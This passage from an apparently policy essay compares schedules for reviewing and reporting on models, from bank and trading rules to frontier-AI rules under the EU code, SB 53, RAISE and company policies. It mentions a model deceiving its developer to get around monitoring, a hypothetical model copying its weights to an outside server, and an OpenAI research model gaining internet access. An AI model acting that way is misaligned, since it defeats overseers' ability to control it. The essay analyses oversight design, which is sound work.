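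The evidence on drift partly supports this flexibility. A model of antibiotic resistance may need no change after a year, while a forecast of hospital beds can go wrong within months, so a single interval would mean checking some models too often and others too rarely. But a low-risk label can go out of date, as the grades of England's "outstanding" schools did, so a bank should still set its own maximum interval between reviews for every model.

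The new guidance also excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI. The agencies call these novel and rapidly evolving, and plan to ask the public for information about how banks use them. The guidance covers the bank's lending program because it is a statistical model. It would not cover a chatbot that summarised each applicant's finances for the loan officer, although an error in the summary could change the decision just as easily.

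### Trading systems

A faulty trading program can lose millions of dollars in minutes, as Knight Capital's did. The loss is visible almost at once, so regulators have been able to rely on fast triggers, but they have also kept a yearly review.

Under EU rules that took effect in 2018, investment firms that trade by algorithm must assess and validate their systems, algorithms and controls every year. A firm's risk managers write a validation report, internal auditors check it if the firm has any, and senior management approves it. The firm must also test whether its systems can handle twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months. Between reviews, staff must monitor trading in real time, receive alerts within five seconds of the event that triggers them, and be able to cancel all open orders immediately.

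The annual assessment is still a self-assessment, so it could fail as Knight's yearly reviews did, by confirming only that controls exist. The stress test is harder to reduce to a formality because it measures whether the systems can handle the volume.

The US SEC adopted Regulation SCI in 2014 for exchanges, clearing houses and some other large trading platforms. These organizations must review their systems at least once a year, with a few parts on a longer cycle. They must also notify the SEC immediately when responsible staff have a reasonable basis to conclude that a serious disruption, intrusion or breach of the rules has occurred, and follow up in writing within 24 hours. They can leave disruptions with little or no effect for a quarterly report.

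These deadlines are far shorter than the 30 days that makers of medical devices usually have, but they also start only when someone recognises the problem. An exchange whose software gives some customers slightly worse prices might not notice for months. The yearly review is more likely to find such a fault, provided reviewers check actual trades against the rules.

### Changes approved in advance for medical AI

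Correcting a medical model that has drifted means changing a product regulators have already authorised. A manufacturer that significantly changes a device normally needs the FDA to review it again, which discourages frequent updates.

In December 2022 Congress let the FDA approve some changes in advance, through a *predetermined change control plan*. Under the agency's AI guidance, finalised in December 2024, the plan describes the intended changes and how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. For example, a plan for software that estimates the risk of kidney injury might allow the manufacturer to recalibrate it on new patients' data, provided the new version passes fixed tests of accuracy in each age group. The manufacturer could then install that update without another application, but would need a new review to make the software predict a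 different disease.

Such a plan removes a reason to leave a drifting model alone. It also requires the manufacturer to decide what counts as an acceptable update before it has a struggling product to defend. But permission to correct a model doesn't oblige the manufacturer to check it. A manufacturer could have an approved plan for years without learning that its model needed an update, especially if hospitals don't send it their patients' outcomes.

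The FDA has moved more slowly on monitoring devices after they are in use. In September 2025 it requested public comment on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in practice, including what should trigger a closer evaluation and how to respond when performance falls. The request was not guidance and created no new duties. The studies of drift suggest one answer to these questions. Manufacturers could be required to compare predictions with outcomes for each patient group on a fixed schedule, and to do so sooner if an alarm detects a change in the inputs. Hospitals would have to share the outcomes, and someone would have to pay for collecting them.

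## Review dates and triggers in rules for advanced AI

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, replace them every few months, whereas a bank's lending model may drift without anyone changing it. Each new frontier model may be able to do things the last one couldn't. Rules for these companies mainly cover rare and severe harm, such as help with making biological weapons or the loss of control over an AI system. The people who wrote the rules therefore had to choose review dates for systems that change quickly, with few past disasters to learn from.

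In the European Union, developers can sign the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary code that helps them show they comply with the EU's AI Act. California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025, and the AGORA database of AI laws reproduces its text (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The AI developer Anthropic also sets dates in its voluntary rules, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

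| Rules | Fixed dates | What triggers an extra review or report | Deadline after an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Updated report on the most capable models every 6 months; assessment of the safety framework every 12 months | Chosen points in development; release of a model; a material change, incident or near miss | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| SB 53 | Framework review every year; summaries of risk from internal use every 3 months or on another reasonable schedule | Release of a new or substantially modified model | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
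| RAISE Act | Framework review every year | Transparency reports, much as in California | 72 hours |
| Anthropic's policy | Risk report every 3 to 6 months; outside check of procedures about once a year | Release of a significantly more capable model; discovery of significantly greater risk from an internal model | None set |

### Light tests and full assessments in the EU code

A developer that signs the code writes a safety framework, which sets out how it will assess and limit its models' most serious risks. In it, the developer has to name and justify "trigger points" for light evaluations, such as quick automated tests. It can define these points by time, by the computing power used in training, by stage of development, or by who can use the model and with what tools. For example, it might run the tests every month, after each doubling of computing power, and before its own staff start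 to use the model. The monthly test would be a routine review, although the code also calls it a trigger point.

The light tests don't have to meet the code's standards for full evaluations, so they are easy enough to repeat. If the tests, monitoring or an incident gives cause for concern, the developer widens the assessment or carries out a full one.

Every model needs a full assessment before release, and the developer sends the results to the EU's AI Office in a model report. Under Measure 7.6 of the code, the developer must update this report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. For example, further training or new tools may have made the model more capable, or people may have started to use it differently. An incident or near miss involving a similar model also counts, so one company's accident can start reviews at several others.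 An advance in testing methods that makes the old results look unreliable counts too, even if the model hasn't changed.

A developer that deliberately changes a model must update its report on the model before releasing the change. In other cases, it has a "reasonable amount of time" after learning of the problem. For its most capable models, it must also update the report at least every six months, even if it hasn't noticed a problem. It can skip this update if the model hasn't changed, if it will release a more capable one within a month, or if the model counts as similar to, or safer than, one already known to be safe. The exception for unchanged models is a weak point, because users can discover dangerous new uses for them, which the developer would have to notice without a scheduled review.

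The developer must also assess the framework itself every 12 months after a model's release, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think that the framework is inadequate or that it isn't following the framework. The developer checks whether the framework suits the models it expects to build over the next 12 months, and lists any cases where it broke its own rules. This self-assessment has the same weakness as Knight Capital's annual reviews.

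Model reports give the AI Office more to check because they must include at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. If one output in ten shows a problem, five examples have a 41% chance of including at least one problematic output.

Commitment 9 of the code sets the deadlines for reporting incidents. A developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. It must report even if it only reasonably suspects that its model was involved. It then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days after that.

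As with medical devices, these periods start only when the developer learns of its model's involvement. Signatories must also look for incidents in sources such as police and media reports, social media and research papers, and tell users how to report an incident.

### California and New York

SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heavier duties apply only to those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and review it at least once a year. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

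When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk. Only making a model available to outsiders counts as a release, so a company could use a powerful new model internally for months, perhaps to help build the next one, without having to publish this summary.

The three-month summaries partly fill this gap. Large developers send them confidentially to the state's Office of Emergency Services to report on catastrophic risk from the internal use of models. A developer can choose another "reasonable schedule" if it tells the office in writing, and the law doesn't define what is reasonable. The law sets when summaries are due, but the developer's own framework determines how often it makes the assessments, so a developer that rarely assessed its internal models would have little to send.

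Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow. Three of its four categories require that harm has already happened. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

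If a model copied its own weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to an outside server and nobody was hurt, a developer that had signed the EU code would have five days to report this as a cybersecurity breach. In California, a developer would have to report it only if the model had used the kind of deception that state law covers. Near misses are usually much more common than disasters, so overseers who hear only of disasters have few cases to learn from.

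New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and its final version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act will require large developers to have a framework and review it at least annually, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The final amendments brought the act closer to California's law, but New York's deadline for reporting incidents is shorter.

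MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the act kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents but lost the third-party audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts. This deadline speeds up reports of incidents that developers recognise, but auditors and whistleblowers could have revealed incidents that developers had missed or hidden.

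A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the act (according to the law firm Davis Polk). The office will also be able to make rules, according to a later version of the Wiley summary (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026), so some details may change.

### Anthropic's move from three months to six

Under its first policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic planned to test its models at least every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective computing power, a measure that combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the methods. In a history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that one round of tests ended three days after the three-month limit and that the extra days made the tests better. In October 2024, it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. According to the policy's changelog, the shorter interval had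 pushed teams to test often instead of testing more thoroughly and improving their methods.

The formula for imperfect reviews shows when this trade is worthwhile. If rushed tests every three months each have a 50% chance of detecting a dangerous ability, the mean detection delay is 4.5 months. Tests every six months give the same mean delay if each has an 80% chance. Anthropic had some reason to worry about test quality. It admitted that some of its tests had omitted basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step, so they may have understated what the models could do.

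Still, a three-day overrun is weak evidence for adding three months. The account also comes from the company, which saved work by making the change, and it includes no measure of how much the later tests improved.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. It now promises a risk report every three to six months, covering all its public models and its riskiest internal ones. Between reports, it must publish an extra analysis if it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. No deadline applies until the company makes that determination.

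Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, lets each report describe the company as it was up to 30 days before publication. This gives the writers time to check their work, but the information may already be a month old when the report appears, and seven months old just before the next one is due.

The company can also change its own triggers. It issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026, and two of them changed how it defined the threshold for automated AI research. It recorded both changes publicly and said the threshold had been hard to define. The company would have found it harder to change a trigger set by a regulator, though a bad definition might also have stayed in place longer.

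### What METR found between two reports

Anthropic's second *Risk Report*, published on 14 August 2026, considers, among other subjects, whether AI was speeding up the company's own research. Under the policy, Anthropic crosses its threshold if it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because of automated research, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. The company said it did not believe its models had crossed the threshold.

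Anthropic had also invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to look at its internal data and interview its staff. METR spent about 11 weeks on this and published its results on 5 November. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives the range as 1.3 to 3 times, and reports METR's best guess that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

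In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that the August report had understated the acceleration. METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

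The two accounts differed partly because one was older. Two more unreleased models finished training between August and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, and METR could use their test scores. A quarterly report would have been due in mid-November and could have included both models, but reports are due every six months, so the next one isn't due until February 2027.

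Age explains only part of the disagreement, because METR also disagreed about the July models, which the August report covered. If the same people had reviewed the same evidence again in September, they might well have reached the same conclusion. METR also had the benefit of hindsight from the later models, since a change in a trend is easier to recognise once it has continued.

Very frequent reports also help little with some trends, because those trends take too long to measure. After a year of benchmark scores, the estimated growth rate was 1.9 times the old one, but the 95% confidence interval still ran from 1.5 to 2.8. A monthly report would add at most one new model, and its estimate could rise or fall by chance.

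A model release had already given the public a partial update between the fixed dates for risk reports. About six weeks before METR published, Anthropic's safety document for the new model estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Outsiders can't fully check METR's work either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, accepted that the redactions made checking harder, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up AI development too.

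The episode suggests that who reviews the evidence matters as much as when. The policy requires an outside review only if a report both has significant redactions and covers a model that crosses the research threshold, or if the trust that helps govern Anthropic requests one. Anthropic's judgement that it had not crossed the threshold therefore helped determine whether anyone else had to check that judgement. Anthropic invited METR to review the evidence anyway, but a less willing company could have used the same rule to avoid a review.

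*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary, says the August report also disclosed an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers, the programs that block dangerous requests, which the company had not noticed earlier. A gap that long would span at least one review on a six-month cycle. To catch it sooner, reviewers would have to send test requests through the classifiers much more often than every six months.

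### Triggers that follow the pace of progress

When progress speeds up, more changes in six months than before. Anthropic's policy gives the example of effective computing power that normally grows ninefold in a year. If the pace of progress doubled, it would grow 81-fold in a year, as much as it normally grows in two.

| | Ninefold growth a year | 81-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Growth between six-monthly reviews | 3 times | 9 times |
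| Time between reviews triggered by fourfold growth | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |

The main argument for triggers based on computing power or capability is that nobody has to rewrite them when progress speeds up. Under the formula for routine reviews, if dangerous changes arise twice as often but each does the same harm, the best interval falls from six months to 4.2 months rather than three. It falls to three months if each change also does twice as much harm.

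Anthropic's first policy also aimed for a safety margin. Its tests were supposed to show that a model's effective computing power could grow sixfold before the model became dangerous. With ninefold growth a year, a passed test would have remained valid for almost ten months. With 81-fold growth, it would have remained valid for less than five, so the next six-monthly test would have come a month too late. But Anthropic found that it couldn't predict the margin with confidence, and dropped the figure in 2024. As with cracks in an aircraft, inspectors can rely on a warning only if they know roughly how long before the failure it will come.

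A capability trigger needs a test that can still distinguish between strong models, and such tests are becoming scarce. In March 2026, METR tried to measure the length of task, in hours of human work, that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos could complete half the time. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives the result as at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55. That result could not have shown whether the model had passed a trigger set at 24 hours, because the interval extends well below and far above that threshold. Only five of METR's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more.

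*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Anthropic's own best task-based tests for automated research have saturated, meaning models already score near the maximum. A saturated test can't trigger a review, because its score no longer changes when the model improves.

A simpler trigger can make it easier to tell when a review is due. In February 2026 Anthropic said it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had crossed an earlier version of its research threshold, and that ruling this out required more subjective judgement than it would like. It had therefore promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, an existing model. People can usually agree that one model is better than another long before they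 agree that it has crossed a particular threshold. The drawback is that some reports will cover models that didn't need one.

### OpenAI's pause and reviews by stage

In September 2026, a research model at OpenAI gained limited access to the internet. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It described the pause and the changes that followed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

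OpenAI began by stopping the work, unlike the FAA after the first 737 MAX crash. The pause lasted 11 days, but its length doesn't show whether OpenAI dealt with the problem quickly or restarted too soon.

OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by its own staff, and another before release. It has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. A six-monthly report, by contrast, may describe a model that staff have already used for months. These reviews also become more frequent as a company develops models faster, because each new model needs them.

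But a review at each stage doesn't limit how long a model can stay at that stage. A model could remain in staff use for a year while employees gave it more tools and responsibility, and no review would be due until someone wanted to release it. A maximum time at each stage, or a new review whenever the model gained important new access, would fill this gap.

Reviews between stages would not have prevented the September incident either, because it involved a model still in research. OpenAI dealt with that stage separately. It now runs frontier training without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, but someone still has to notice the problem and give the order.

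### The burden of reporting

A developer covered by the EU code and both state laws, and with a schedule like Anthropic's, would have 11 to 13 reviews or reports due on fixed dates each year: two EU model reports, four summaries for California, three framework reviews and two to four risk reports. Incidents and new models would add to the total. Much of the content would overlap, but different definitions limit how far one document can meet all the requirements. Anthropic, for example, uses separate documents for laws such as SB 53 that define catastrophic risk in their own terms.

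Frequent reports take up readers' time as well as the safety teams'. Anthropic's August report is 186 pages long, and a regulator who received one that long from each developer every quarter might stop reading them closely.

The rules already ease the burden of compliance somewhat. Developers who follow the EU code can reuse parts of earlier assessments that are still valid, and SB 53 spares smaller companies its heavier duties. California can accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reports, and New York's new office will be able to do the same.

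If reusing earlier work cuts the cost of each review to a quarter, the best interval between reviews is half as long under the square-root formula. A developer could therefore update the parts of a report that have changed every three months and redo the whole report once a year. But each update could repeat an old mistake, as happened when the FAA and Boeing relied on an outdated safety assessment of the 737 MAX.

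Long reports can still be worth the trouble. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of AI companies, was at first sceptical of Anthropic's risk reports. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, he says he was wrong, because the company disclosed a lot of information that it didn't have to, some of it alarming.

### Whether any of these schedules works

No published study appears to have compared developers on different review schedules, and most of the rules are too new to allow a comparison. New York's law isn't in force yet, and California's first annual summary of incidents is due in January 2027. Anthropic has published two risk reports under its current policy. It lengthened its review interval, which shows that three months was difficult for one company's teams in 2024, when they had less help from AI than they would have now.

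The evidence for outside review is somewhat better. In May 2026, METR found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and it expected the company to revise the text (METR, 2026). In November it criticized the same part of the August report. These two cases involve only one company and one reviewer, and they don't show that the reviews made anyone safer. METR takes no payment for such work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, but it depends on developers for access.

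The depth of these reviews varies too. For another part of the August report, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, though it redacted nothing. The study of internal data took 11 weeks. If every quarterly report needed such a study, the reviewers would have two weeks between studies.

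The EU's incident reports could eventually provide direct evidence on the timing of reviews. Developers must report an incident within days of learning that their model was involved, and must state when it began or give their best estimate. The AI Office could therefore estimate how long each incident went undetected, and record whether a light test, a six-monthly update, a complaint or an outside reviewer revealed it. If six-monthly updates rarely revealed anything new, there would be reason to change what they examine or do them less often.

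Faults that nobody noticed would be missing from this record, so the office would also need outside experts to examine a few randomly chosen models each year.
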